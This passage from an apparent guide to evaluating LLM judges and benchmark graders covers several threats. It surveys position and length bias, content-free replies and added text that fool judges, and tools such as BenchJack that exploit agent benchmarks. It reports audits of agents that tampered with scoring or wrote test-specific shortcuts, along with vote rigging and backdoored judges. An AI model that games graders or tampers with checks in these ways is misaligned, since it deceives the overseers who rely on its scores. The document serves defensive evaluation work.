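Now suppose X is longer, and the judge adds a bonus of l points for length. The measured difference is d + l in both orders, so averaging the two doesn't remove the bonus, and neither does repeating the comparison. Averaging and repetition also don't help if the judge doesn't know a fact or overlooks the same error every time.

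Even the position bonus cancels out completely only if the judge gives scores. If the judge only picks a winner and b is larger than d, X and Y each win once, so they tie although X is slightly better.

Layout effects are easier to prevent than to average out, because a program can give all outputs the same spacing before the judge reads them. Length is harder to standardise, since shortening an answer may remove something useful. Some leaderboards instead adjust the overall results for length. This adjustment changes a model's win rate but none of the individual verdicts (Ayyagari, 2026, *Pinned and Still Unstable*).

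Length bias may be a smaller problem than it was. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict for any of 21 judges (below 0.011). But they used ordinary answers, and if the longer ones tended to be worse, that could have hidden a preference for length. They also used only one set of instructions. Yang and colleagues, who used other datasets, found that stronger judges had less length bias but still had some. A designer should still test length with content held constant.

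### How many times to repeat a verdict

Random changes between runs do average out. Many evaluators try to prevent them by setting the judge's temperature to zero. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and some evaluators forget to set it. Tamba (2026) reports in *Necessary but Not Sufficient* that a safety-testing tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute left the temperature at the provider's default of 1.0, so borderline outputs could pass in one run and fail in the next.

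A judge's verdicts can change between runs even at temperature zero. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each on the same answers, and two runs of the same judge disagreed on 0.13% to 9.7% of comparisons, depending on the judge and the benchmark. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, two runs disagreed on about 5% of all comparisons, and on about 40% of those where its verdict changed at least once in the ten runs. These changes mostly cancelled out in the overall results, and the top three and top five models were the same in all ten runs. With two Claude Sonnet judges, the top three or top five differed in about half of the pairs of runs.

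Making a judge give the same verdict every time doesn't necessarily make the verdict better. *Rating Roulette* found that turning off random sampling reduced agreement with human ratings. A judge can also look more stable than it is if the provider returns a stored response instead of running the model again. Norman and colleagues therefore recommend turning this storage off and running the judge at least three times, while Ayyagari recommends at least five runs.

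An evaluator can also take a majority vote over several runs. If the runs are independent and only two verdicts are possible, the number of runs needed depends on how often the judge departs from its usual verdict.

| Share of runs with the less common verdict | Votes needed for the majority to match the usual verdict 95% of the time |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3 |
| 20% | 7 |
| 30% | 15 |
| 40% | about 65 |

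*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how often a judge's verdict changes when the same comparison is repeated. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compared two answers to each of 29 questions 50 times at a temperature of 1.0. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority. A single verdict matched the 50-run majority 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% agreement took a majority vote of 3 runs, and reaching 95% took 11.

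In the full results, 15 votes reached only 90% on questions with high variance, and even 50 were not enough for 95%, although the paper's summary gives 15 as the number of votes needed. These questions made up 15 of the 29, partly because Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality.

These numbers may not apply to other judges, since both models came from the same provider. Yagubyan also randomised the order of the answers, so some of the changes came from position bias rather than chance. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the average share of minority verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

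An evaluator can save money by running every comparison a few times, half in each order, and adding runs only where the verdicts differ. If a comparison is still close after 15 or 20 runs, reporting a tie is more informative than paying for dozens more. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) supports varying the order, based on tests of judges that chose a score from a list. In 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, ten runs with the list in balanced orders agreed better with human ratings than ten runs in one fixed order. The other 4 were inconclusive.

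## Testing against outputs made to win the score

Calibration sets and perturbation tests measure how a judge handles ordinary outputs, not outputs made to win its approval. Suppose a judge accepts 1% of ordinary wrong answers, but accepts every answer of an unusual kind that makes up one in 10,000 wrong answers. A calibration set of 1,000 wrong answers would have about a 90% chance of containing none of that kind, and the judge's specificity would then appear to be about 99%. But a model that wrote only answers of that kind would score 100%. Trying many outputs or training on the judge's verdicts can lead a model to such answers, because both methods favour outputs that score well.

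*AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) tested eight LLM judges that looked accurate on ordinary answers, accepting at least 96% of the reference answers and at most 2% of the wrong ones. The researchers then added short pieces of text to wrong answers and counted an answer as accepted if the judge accepted it with any of the additions. With a pool of about 830 additions, Omni-Judge, which is built on a Llama model, accepted 58.1% of the wrong answers.

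An evaluator can test for such weaknesses in stages, starting with submissions that take no effort to make.

### Submissions that do nothing

An agent that does nothing should get the lowest possible score. On a test with four options per question, always choosing the same letter should score about 25%. If a submission that takes no skill scores higher than expected, the benchmark is faulty.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports a large fault of this kind in τ-bench, where agents handle customer requests using a database. In the airline part, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the rules and refuse, but the oracle only checks that the database hasn't changed. An agent that returned nothing therefore scored 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o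 scored 35%. In the retail part, 6% of tasks have the same fault.

This also makes other agents' scores hard to interpret. If an agent scores 60% on the airline tasks, it may have solved anywhere from 35% to 97% of the possible ones, depending on how many impossible tasks it passed. Reporting the two groups separately would remove this uncertainty.

Other simple submissions expose different faults. Some τ-bench tasks only require the reply to contain certain text, so an agent that printed the whole database passed them. In WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, an LLM judge accepted empty replies to questions with no available answer. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) check for such faults while building each of the 26 long engineering tasks in *OWE-Bench*. They confirm that a missing or invalid submission gets the lowest score and that the unchanged starting solution gets the expected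 baseline score.

The simplest test for a judge that makes pairwise choices is to submit the same answer twice. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) did this on 102 tasks with two Qwen judges, and both called a tie every time. A judge that ties everything would also pass this test, so the researchers paired good answers with bad ones too. Qwen2.5-32B chose the good answer 82% of the time with a neutral prompt but only 59% with a stricter one. Blank answers need a separate test. In an earlier experiment, Llama-3.1-8B tied all 40 pairs of identical texts but picked a winner in all 80 comparisons between two empty or blank answers.

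Testing with plain constant outputs can also miss a serious weakness. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which a 2023 version of GPT-4 compared a model's answers with those of a reference model. The researchers submitted the same text in reply to all 805 instructions. Texts containing only self-praise or a request to win had win rates below 1%. A text designed to confuse the judge about which parts of its prompt were the answers reached 76.8%, and an automated search raised this to 86.5%. The best verified model's win rate was 57.5%.

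Similar texts slightly outscored the best verified models on two other preference benchmarks, Arena-Hard-Auto and MT-Bench. The search used instructions from another dataset, so keeping the benchmark's own questions secret would not have prevented the result. An adjustment meant to stop models from winning with long answers raised the constant text's win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%, because the text was short. The judge is now obsolete, but the experiment is a good reason to test with more than plain constants.

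### Content-free answers given to LLM judges

A judge that has the reference answer may still accept a reply that contains no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered this while training a model on verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*). The trained model's replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words) and contained only generic phrases that introduce a solution without giving one, yet the judge kept accepting them.

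The researchers then tested other judges with ten content-free replies, including a blank, single punctuation marks and similar introductory phrases. The table shows the percentage of these replies that each judge accepted on one set of general questions.

| Judge | Average of the ten replies | Most successful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 66.2 | 79.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 70.5 |
| Omni-Judge | 19.6 | 54.1 |
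| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 | 15.7 |
| o1 | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7 | 4.1 |
| Master-RM-7B (retrained) | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The larger Qwen judge did much worse than the smaller one. The results also depend on the questions. Gupta and Joshi give averages of 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 6.0% for o1, presumably across all five sets of questions in the study.

Asking the judge to reason step by step, or taking a majority vote, did not reliably help. Removing the question from the prompt helped a lot, perhaps because the judge had been reacting to the question instead of comparing the reply with the reference. But a judge sometimes needs the question to decide whether the reply matches the reference.

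Zhao and colleagues also retrained a judge to resist these replies. They started with 160,000 labelled answers from an earlier project, then added 20,000 GPT-4o-mini solutions, which they cut off after the first sentence and labelled as wrong. None of the added texts matched the ten test replies. The retrained 7-billion-parameter judge still agreed closely with people on ordinary answers (kappa 0.90).

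An earlier judge, trained from the same base model on just the original 160,000 answers, already accepted only 0.1% of the content-free replies on the questions in the table. On a second set, the base model accepted a blank reply 17.1% of the time, the earlier judge 11.5% and the retrained one 0.1%, so the extra examples mattered most there. Even with them, a larger retrained judge still accepted one of the punctuation marks 5.1% of the time on the second set. In the later test with added text, the retrained judge accepted none of 200 wrong answers.

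Newer judges may be more resistant, but the evidence is limited. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested several judges, including Qwen3.6, before using any for training. It estimated how many content-free replies each judge would reward per training step. A judge that accepted 10% of such replies would reward about one per step if they made up 4% of the model's replies. For one judge and two kinds of reply, the estimate stayed below 0.17 per step, which implies the judge accepted less than about 2% of them. An evaluator can easily run this kind of test on the judge they plan to use.

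A judge can also apply a rubric correctly and still pass a bad answer if the rubric has gaps. In *RubricArmor* (2026), a language model tries to write a complete, plausible answer that meets every criterion but fails the task. The model has to explain what is wrong with the answer, and a separate verifier decides whether it meets the criteria. If the answer meets them all, the rubric needs a new or clearer criterion.

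### Searching the whole scoring system

An agent benchmark has many more parts that can go wrong, including files, network access and scoring programs. BenchJack, a tool from the University of California, Berkeley, uses a coding agent to search them all. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, describe how it works:

1. The coding agent maps the scoring system and notes where it handles anything that a tested agent controls.
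2. It looks for eight kinds of flaw, such as answers that a tested agent can read or a scoring program that shares the agent's workspace.
3. It builds an exploit, runs it and improves it to win as many tasks as possible.

The exploit must go through the benchmark's official program with a default or minimal agent, and use only information and actions available to a model during the test. It also must not solve the tasks, so a high score confirms that the exploit works.

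In April 2026, the Berkeley team announced results for eight agent benchmarks. Buntz reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (2026) that the team's exploits scored 100% on five benchmarks, roughly 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld, without solving any tasks. Wang and colleagues later tested ten benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine. They also list 219 flaws, some of which may be harmless unless combined with others.

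A working exploit doesn't mean that published scores came from cheating, because a tested model may not use the flaw. But some models have used such flaws. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model whose reported score on SWE-bench was 81.4%. It had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' histories.

The team then had another coding agent repair the benchmarks. One round of repairs stopped nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones when it searched again. Its success rate fell by more than half on only four of the benchmarks. After three rounds of repairs on those four, it could exploit fewer than 10% of the tasks, and none on WebArena or OSWorld. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, remained highly exploitable after their single round. Wang and colleagues explain that some benchmarks need a new design,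 for example because the agent and the scoring program share an environment.

An attacker can also look for wrong solutions to individual tasks, like the mutants SWE-ABS used for coding tests. Such exploits are harder to confirm, because the attacker may write a correct solution by accident. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked Claude models to write wrong patches for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see any of the reference patch, 31% of its passing "exploits" were the correct fix. Showing it part of the patch as an example of what to avoid reduced this to 4%.

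Rajan therefore ran each passing patch alongside the reference patch on a range of inputs and counted the patch as an exploit if its results differed. Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits for 22.4% of the tasks, and Sonnet 5.5 for an average of 57.8% over three runs. Sonnet 5.5's patches differed from the reference on an input described in the issue for only 21.8% of the tasks, so not all of the exploits were clearly wrong.

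Repairs also need to be checked by running the tests. The reference patch failed 61.9% of the new tests that a language model wrote to block the exploits, so those tests would have rejected correct work. An LLM judge reported that seven exploitable tasks had been fixed, but running the tests confirmed only one of the fixes.

### Auditing real runs

Reading the records of real runs can show what models actually did, which a search for possible exploits does not. Cole and colleagues audited all 2,912 trials behind the OWE-Bench leaderboard, in which 14 models each attempted every task eight times.

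The audit counted a trial as an exploit attempt only if the agent took an action to raise its score without doing the engineering work, and its commands made that purpose clear. Examples include changing the scoring system, trying to recover hidden answers and using a gap in the checks. Failed and reverted attempts also counted. An agent's written reasoning could support a finding but wasn't required, because some models reveal much more of their reasoning than others. Agents were allowed to use public methods and code.

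Language models read every trial, and people checked each counted finding against the agent's commands, the task instructions and the grader. The audit found attempts in 38 trials (1.3%). Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest rate, with 11 attempts in 208 trials. Eight attempts earned some credit, which the researchers set to zero. This lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points and didn't change the rankings.

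The count depends partly on the definition. Ten of the 38 attempts reused published example shapes in a computer-aided design task, and Cole and colleagues call this the least clear-cut kind of attempt. They also list 11 borderline cases that they didn't count.

People would need to read a random sample of the cleared trials to estimate how many attempts the model reviewers missed. If they read 300 and found no attempts, the full set of cleared trials would probably contain fewer than about 29.

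### Defences and their limits

Isolating the grader means scoring the work somewhere the agent can't access. The agent works in one sandbox, a restricted computer environment. When it finishes, a program copies only the required files into a fresh sandbox and runs the scoring code there. This prevents the agent from tampering with the scoring. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, by replacing the tests.

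In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how much isolation helps on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. They then added a repair loop in which one agent attacks the grader and another fixes it. Each repair has to pass a review, accept earlier honest solutions and let a new agent solve the task without hints. The loop used GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model than those in the final tests. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5, as percentages of attempts.

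| | Original | Isolated grader | Isolated and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits without seeing the scoring code | 69.9 | 30.1 | 12.1 |
| Exploits with hints from published ones | 95.4 | 18.3 | 5.2 |
| Exploits after reading the scoring code | 99.3 | 96.1 | 63.1 |
| Honest attempts that passed | 93.1 | 94.4 | 91.2 |

Isolating the grader hardly helped on its own against an attacker who could read the scoring code, because the agent still controlled the files that the grader received. Even after the repairs, that attacker succeeded 63.1% of the time. Once the grader was isolated, attacks that used hints from published exploits worked less well than attacks without hints, so a fixed list of known exploits is a poor test of a benchmark that has changed.

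Hidden tests stop an agent from passing by fitting its solution to the cases it can see. In seven OWE-Bench trials, Gemini 4 Argon wrote shortcuts for functions in the public tests, and all seven trials failed the hidden tests. They also catch honest attempts that are too narrow. On 21 tasks with both visible and hidden cases, models scored 18 points higher on the visible ones.

Hidden tests only help if they stay hidden and differ enough from the visible ones. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that one public coding environment revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another left the correct fix in the project's history. Hidden tests also don't help if an exploit can change the recorded result of any test.

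Adding a second oracle of a different kind makes exploits harder because the output has to pass both. For example, a matching rule would reject a punctuation mark that an LLM judge accepts as an answer. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which, in up to 77.9% of cases, simple patterns fooled judges that write out their verdicts, while models trained to classify answers directly stayed robust. Two LLM judges are a weaker combination because they often make the same mistakes.

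Requiring an output to pass two oracles also rejects more correct outputs. If each oracle accepts 95% of correct outputs and their errors are independent, together they accept only about 90%. An evaluator can avoid some of these false rejects by using the second oracle only to flag suspicious passes for a person to read. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) used a model-based grader as a second check during training and removed the reward from confirmed exploits. Confirmed exploits stayed below 2% of runs, not counting any that the checks missed.

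Auditors can estimate how many exploits they miss by planting known ones, much as they use control items when checking an answer key. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) adds exploits to text-based games in a way that lets a program detect whether an agent used them. An auditor can mix runs that used such exploits into the real ones and count how many the reviewers notice. OWE-Bench's developers could do something similar with runs from their earlier tests, in which they told agents to raise their scores without doing the work. But agents told to cheat may do so more obviously than others, which would make the reviewers seem better at catching exploits than they are.

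### What a clean result means

A search that finds no exploit shows only that this attacker failed with this amount of effort. Rajan's AI attackers failed on all 61 tasks they tried from a science benchmark. If those tasks were a random sample, the same attackers would probably succeed on less than 5% of similar ones. That limit doesn't apply to a stronger attacker or a different method. Rajan also altered the reference outputs and checked whether the graders still accepted them, which exposed weaknesses that the attacks had missed.

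Attackers also find more exploits when they make more attempts. Sonnet 5.5 found exploits for 28 or 29 of the 49 coding tasks in each of three runs, but for 35 across all three. A report that an attacker found no exploits should therefore state which attacker it was, how many attempts it made and whether it could read the scoring code.

Training a model on an oracle's verdicts can amount to a far longer search for exploits than any audit. *Avalon-M1* describes tasks that were audited before training began but still needed 305 fixes across 114 code repositories during the run. Some of those fixes repaired broken tasks rather than closing exploits.

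## When the evaluator has an interest in the result

Some oracles favor one result even when no one is trying to fool them. A company may use its own model to judge its other models, and a voter on a public leaderboard may want a particular model to win. Paid annotators earn more by finishing quickly, whether or not they read the outputs.

### Judges that score their own family

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) revisits an influential 2024 study in which Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had language models compare news summaries. The models tended to prefer their own summaries, and the models that were better at recognising their own text preferred it more strongly.

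A judge may score its own answers higher because they are better, which wouldn't be bias. If its answers are right 80% of the time and another model's 60%, even a perfect judge would score its own higher on average. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with scores from a more trusted source.

Without a trusted source, an evaluator can compare several judges on the same outputs. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open-weight model families choose between answers from all four. The table shows how often each family's answers won, counting a tie as half a win.

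| Answers from | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points (before rounding) |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |

The Qwen and Yi judges each rated their own family's answers higher than the other judges did, and by the same amount. Their scores alone would suggest that only the Qwen judge was biased, because it rated Qwen's answers 16 points above the other families', while the Yi judge rated Yi's no higher than the rest. That difference arose because Qwen's answers were rated highly by the other judges too, and Yi's were rated poorly.

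The differences slightly overstate the bias, because each of the other judges also favours its own family at the others' expense. Compared with the average of all four judges, a family's own judge favoured it by about 5 points. The judges favoured text they found more predictable, which may explain part of the bias. Accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. The models date from 2024, so newer judges may behave differently.

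A judge may also vote for its own wrong answers because it can't tell which answer is right. To test this, Roytburg and colleagues took cases where a judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's and replaced the judge's answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. On reading-comprehension questions, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers a 35% chance of being the better one, but it gave other models' wrong answers about 29%. A Qwen judge preferred other models' wrong answers to its own. Gemma 2 9B still showed a large bias on open-ended instructions, where it gave its own inferior answers 44% and other models' about 21%. When the researchers applied this control to four earlier studies, about half of the results lost statistical significance.

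Simple pass/fail criteria don't remove the problem. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked LLM judges whether programs would pass each test in a coding benchmark, then ran the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly passed its own failing programs 1.8 times as often as those of unrelated models. For GPT-5, the ratio was 20, but such mistakes were rare because 97% of its verdicts were correct.

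A high ratio doesn't prove favouritism, because a judge may repeat the mistake it made when it wrote the program. The score it gives its own program would still be too high.

On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five judges as the reference. After they adjusted for each judge's general strictness, GPT-5 scored its own outputs 4.6 points too high, and the small Gemma 3 4B scored its own 10.9 points too high. Llama 4 Maverick showed almost no bias. Some judges are harsher on their own or their model family's outputs, including Llama 3 8B in *Play Favorites* (2025) and a Qwen judge in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026). An evaluator therefore has to test each judge instead of applying a standard correction.

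### A leniency test

Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, describe a test that needs no trusted labels. They used judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to mark short answers to questions about English and Kiswahili, and counted how often one judge accepted an answer that the other two rejected. An evaluator can run this test in four steps:

1. Collect the outputs that the other two judges both rejected.
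2. Separate those from the judge's own provider from the rest.
3. Calculate the share of each group that the judge accepted.
4. Repeat for the other judges.

Suppose the other two judges rejected 200 answers from the judge's own provider and 1,000 from other providers. If the judge accepted 12 of the 200 (6%) and 20 of the 1,000 (2%), it was 4 percentage points more lenient with its own provider. The 95% confidence interval is about 1 to 7 points, so detecting a difference this size takes hundreds of rejected answers.

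A judge that is lenient with everyone would have similar rates in both groups. Having better models doesn't make a provider look favoured, because the test leaves out answers that the other judges accepted.

Lelièvre and colleagues found no meaningful self-preference in English or Kiswahili. But they told the judges to accept only differences in capitalisation, hyphens and spacing, which left little room for favouritism. All three judges agreed on 92% of the English answers and 97% of the Kiswahili ones. The same judges might be less impartial when grading essays.

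The other two judges can also be wrong, so a person should read the answers that only one judge accepted. To find a judge that is unfairly harsh on competitors, the evaluator can count how often that judge alone rejects an answer.

### Rigging a public vote

On Arena, a public leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site calculates the ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a score and assumes that A beats B with a probability of

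e^a / (e^a + e^b),

where a and b are the two models' scores.

An attacker can identify models even when their names are hidden. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), simple classifiers based on word counts recognised most models' answers with over 95% accuracy. The researchers then used records of 1.7 million real votes to simulate an attacker who votes for one model whenever it appears and otherwise doesn't vote.

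| Change in rank | Rigged votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needs so many prompts because any one model rarely appears. Without defences, the attack would cost about $440, mostly for training the classifier. Chatbot Arena already had some defences at the time and said it knew of no real attempts.

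An attacker can also vote in comparisons where the favoured model doesn't appear. To lift A above B, for example, the attacker can vote for C whenever B is compared with C. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated 20,000 rigged votes by an attacker who knew which models were answering. Voting in every comparison raised the favoured model by about 10 places on average, compared with 4 when the attacker voted only in comparisons that included it.

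In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested an even simpler rule: vote for the favoured model if it appears, and otherwise for the weaker of the two. On a dataset of about 100,000 votes, gaining two or three places took fewer than 2,000 rigged votes. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the total number of votes. Arena's main text leaderboard has over 5 million votes, so a similar gain there might take up to 100,000 rigged votes.

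Fleisig and colleagues also found ways to manipulate the ranking without casting a dishonest vote. Adding up to 10,000 comparisons with Hungarian prompts moved the model Reka Core from 33rd to 18th place, because it did relatively well in Hungarian. A company can also submit copies of a model that loses to its own model but beats rival models. Ten such copies moved one model from 19th to 4th place.

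### Defences against rigged votes

Logins, CAPTCHAs and limits on votes per account make rigging more expensive. Rejecting repeated prompts can help more, because the attacker then has to train a new classifier for each prompt, which costs about $2.20. At that price, the 206,000 prompts needed to move a model from 5th to 1st would cost about $450,000. But a company could avoid this cost by building a hidden marker into its own model's answers.

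Leaderboard operators can also look for voters whose choices differ from what the ranking predicts. This catches an attacker who votes randomly when the favoured model is absent, but not one who follows the public ranking in those comparisons. Min and colleagues found that an attacker who cast normal votes about 20% of the time reduced the detection rate to 20% and lost less than 15% of the gain in rank.

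They also tried discarding every vote against a model that had more than a 70% chance of winning. Their attacks still raised the favoured model by 6 or 7 places, and the filter would also discard many honest votes.

The leaderboard can publish a slightly altered ranking to catch attackers who copy it. Attackers who follow it will make choices that normal voters would not. In simulations, larger alterations caught more attackers but made the published ranking less accurate. None of these methods would reliably catch an attacker who hires many people to vote.

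To counter manipulated prompts, Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by language or topic and giving each group equal weight. To counter extra models, they tested a version of the ranking method that gives less weight to wins by weak models. With this version, the largest gain from adding copies fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly.

### How far corrupted verdicts can move a score

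Suppose model A beats model B by 515 votes to 485. If an attacker changes 16 votes from A to B, B wins by 501 to 499. An attacker who can only add votes needs 31 to reverse the result.

In general, if an attacker controls a share e of pass/fail verdicts, the score can move by at most e. Let h be the pass rate among the honest verdicts. The reported score must then lie between

(1 − e)h and (1 − e)h + e.

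Suppose an attacker controls 50 of 1,000 verdicts, and the pass rate among the other 950 is 70%. The reported score will be 66.5% if the attacker fails all 50 outputs, 71.5% if they pass them all, and somewhere in between if they pass only some.

When two models are scored separately, an attacker can change the difference between their scores by up to 2e by raising one and lowering the other. The same is true of a direct vote between them. In the example, changing 1.6% of the votes turned A's lead of 3 percentage points into a deficit of 0.2 points. If an evaluator is confident that attackers control no more than 1% of the verdicts on each model, those attackers can't reverse a lead of more than 2 points.

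This bound applies to simple percentages but not to Bradley–Terry rankings, where a surprising result can affect the ranking much more than an expected one. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes research at MIT and IBM in which removing 2 of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes changed the top-ranked model. In both votes, a leading model had lost to one ranked 43rd or lower. On MT-Bench, which has fixed questions and expert raters, changing the top-ranked model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

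### Medians, majorities and planted items

A median limits the effect of extreme ratings. Suppose seven honest raters score an essay 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8 and 8 out of 10, and two hostile raters each give it a 1. The average falls from 7 to 5.7, but the median stays at 7. The median stays within the range of the honest ratings as long as most raters are honest, but a hostile majority can set it to any score.

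Majority votes protect well against hostile raters only when honest raters agree. Suppose 10% of raters are hostile, and three randomly chosen raters judge each output. At least two of the three are hostile on only 2.8% of outputs. But a single hostile rater has the deciding vote when the two honest raters disagree. If honest raters are right 80% of the time and make independent errors, this happens on another 7.8% of outputs. Attackers can then decide 10.6% of the verdicts, slightly more than the 10% they could decide with one rater per output. If honest raters are right 95% of the time, the total falls to 5.1%.

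When most raters are hostile, voting makes the results worse. If 60% of raters are hostile, they hold a majority on 65% of outputs. The Dawid–Skene model also fails in this case if the hostile raters agree with each other.

Planted items with known answers can catch careless raters. With 20 pass/fail items and a pass mark of 15, a rater who guesses has a 2% chance of passing, while one who is right 90% of the time has a 99% chance. Ten items with a pass mark of 8 are less reliable, because about 5% of guessers would pass and 7% of good raters would fail.

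Planted items only work if raters can't recognise them. If the items are unusually easy or appear repeatedly, an annotator can answer them carefully and guess on the rest. Paid annotators may also share the answers, so the evaluator should replace the items regularly. A rater who wants one model to win can answer honestly on everything except that model's outputs, so the planted items should include both good and bad outputs from every model. Planting items is hard on Arena because users write their own prompts. The closest equivalent there is the altered leaderboard.

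### Tampered labels and judges

Someone with access to the labels or the judge could tamper with them before an evaluation begins. Altered labels in a calibration set can make a biased judge look accurate, and a judge trained on altered examples could pass any output that contains a secret phrase. Evaluators can record a digital fingerprint of the label files and the judge, then check it before each run, but this detects only changes made after the fingerprint was recorded. To look for earlier tampering, independent experts can relabel a random sample. A single altered label looks like an honest mistake, so the experts should also check whether the errors favour one model. A secret phrase is harder to find. If it appears in the outputs under evaluation, a judge from an unrelated developer may reject some outputs that the tampered judge passes, and a person can then read them.

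## Correcting a score for the oracle's errors

An evaluator who has measured an oracle's error rates can use them to estimate the true score from the reported one. This works only if the oracle has the same error rates on the scored outputs as on the calibration set, so it doesn't help against exploits or rigged votes.

### From the true score to the reported score

Let t be a model's true score, meaning the share of its outputs that are correct, and let p be the score that the oracle reports on average. The oracle accepts a share q1 of the correct outputs (its sensitivity) and a share 1 − q0 of the incorrect ones, where q0 is its specificity. Therefore

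p = t·q1 + (1 − t)(1 − q0).

The selective judge from the first section has q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7. If 40% of a model's outputs are correct, the judge rightly accepts 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% of all outputs and wrongly accepts 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%, so the measured score is 54%.

| True score | Reported score | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | +30 points |
| 40% | 54% | +14 |
| 50% | 60% | +10 |
| 75% | 75% | 0 |
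| 90% | 84% | −6 |
| 100% | 90% | −10 |

The formula can also be written as p = (1 − q0) + J·t, where J is Youden's J, here 0.6. The reported gap between two models is therefore J times the true gap. If the true scores are 40% and 50%, the reported scores differ by 6 points, and detecting that gap takes about 2.8 times as many test items as detecting a 10-point gap.

The error changes sign at a true score of 75%, where the judge wrongly rejects 0.75 × 0.1 = 7.5% of all outputs and wrongly accepts 0.25 × 0.3 = 7.5%, so the mistakes cancel out. Lee and colleagues give the general formula for this point, (1 − q0) / (2 − q0 − q1). The same judge overstates the scores of models whose true score is below this point and understates the scores of those above it.

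### Working backwards

Solving the equation for t gives

t = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1).

With this correction, a reported score of 54% becomes (0.54 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 40%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

The evaluator has to estimate q1 and q0 from a calibration set, which adds uncertainty. Suppose the oracle scores n test items, and the calibration set contains m1 correct and m0 incorrect outputs. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected score as approximately

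[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + t²·q1(1 − q1)/m1] / J².

With 1,000 test items and 100 calibration items of each kind, the three terms in the brackets are 0.00025, 0.00076 and 0.00014. Dividing their sum by 0.36 gives a variance of 0.0032, or a standard error of 5.6 points. The corrected score is therefore 40%, plus or minus about 11 points. The uncorrected score has a margin of only about 3 points, but its interval, 51% to 57%, is far from the true score.

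Running the judge on more outputs hardly helps, because it shrinks only the first term. Even with unlimited test items, the margin would be almost 10 points. About two thirds of the variance comes from the estimate of specificity.

Lee and colleagues tested the method with this same judge, simulating 10,000 evaluations for each of 21 true scores. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time. The uncorrected intervals almost never contained it, except at a few true scores.

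If a judge has a specificity of 0.7, even a model with no correct outputs should score 30%. A reported score of 25% would give a corrected score of −8%. Small negative results can happen by chance, but a large one suggests that the error rates don't apply to these outputs.

Correction can also make a score less accurate. If the true score is 75%, the raw score is right on average, and the correction only adds noise. With the sample sizes above, the raw score would typically be closer to the truth for any true score between about 63% and 87%. But an evaluator can't tell whether a model's true score is in that range without the calibration data, and the narrow uncorrected interval would still be misleading near the edges of the range.

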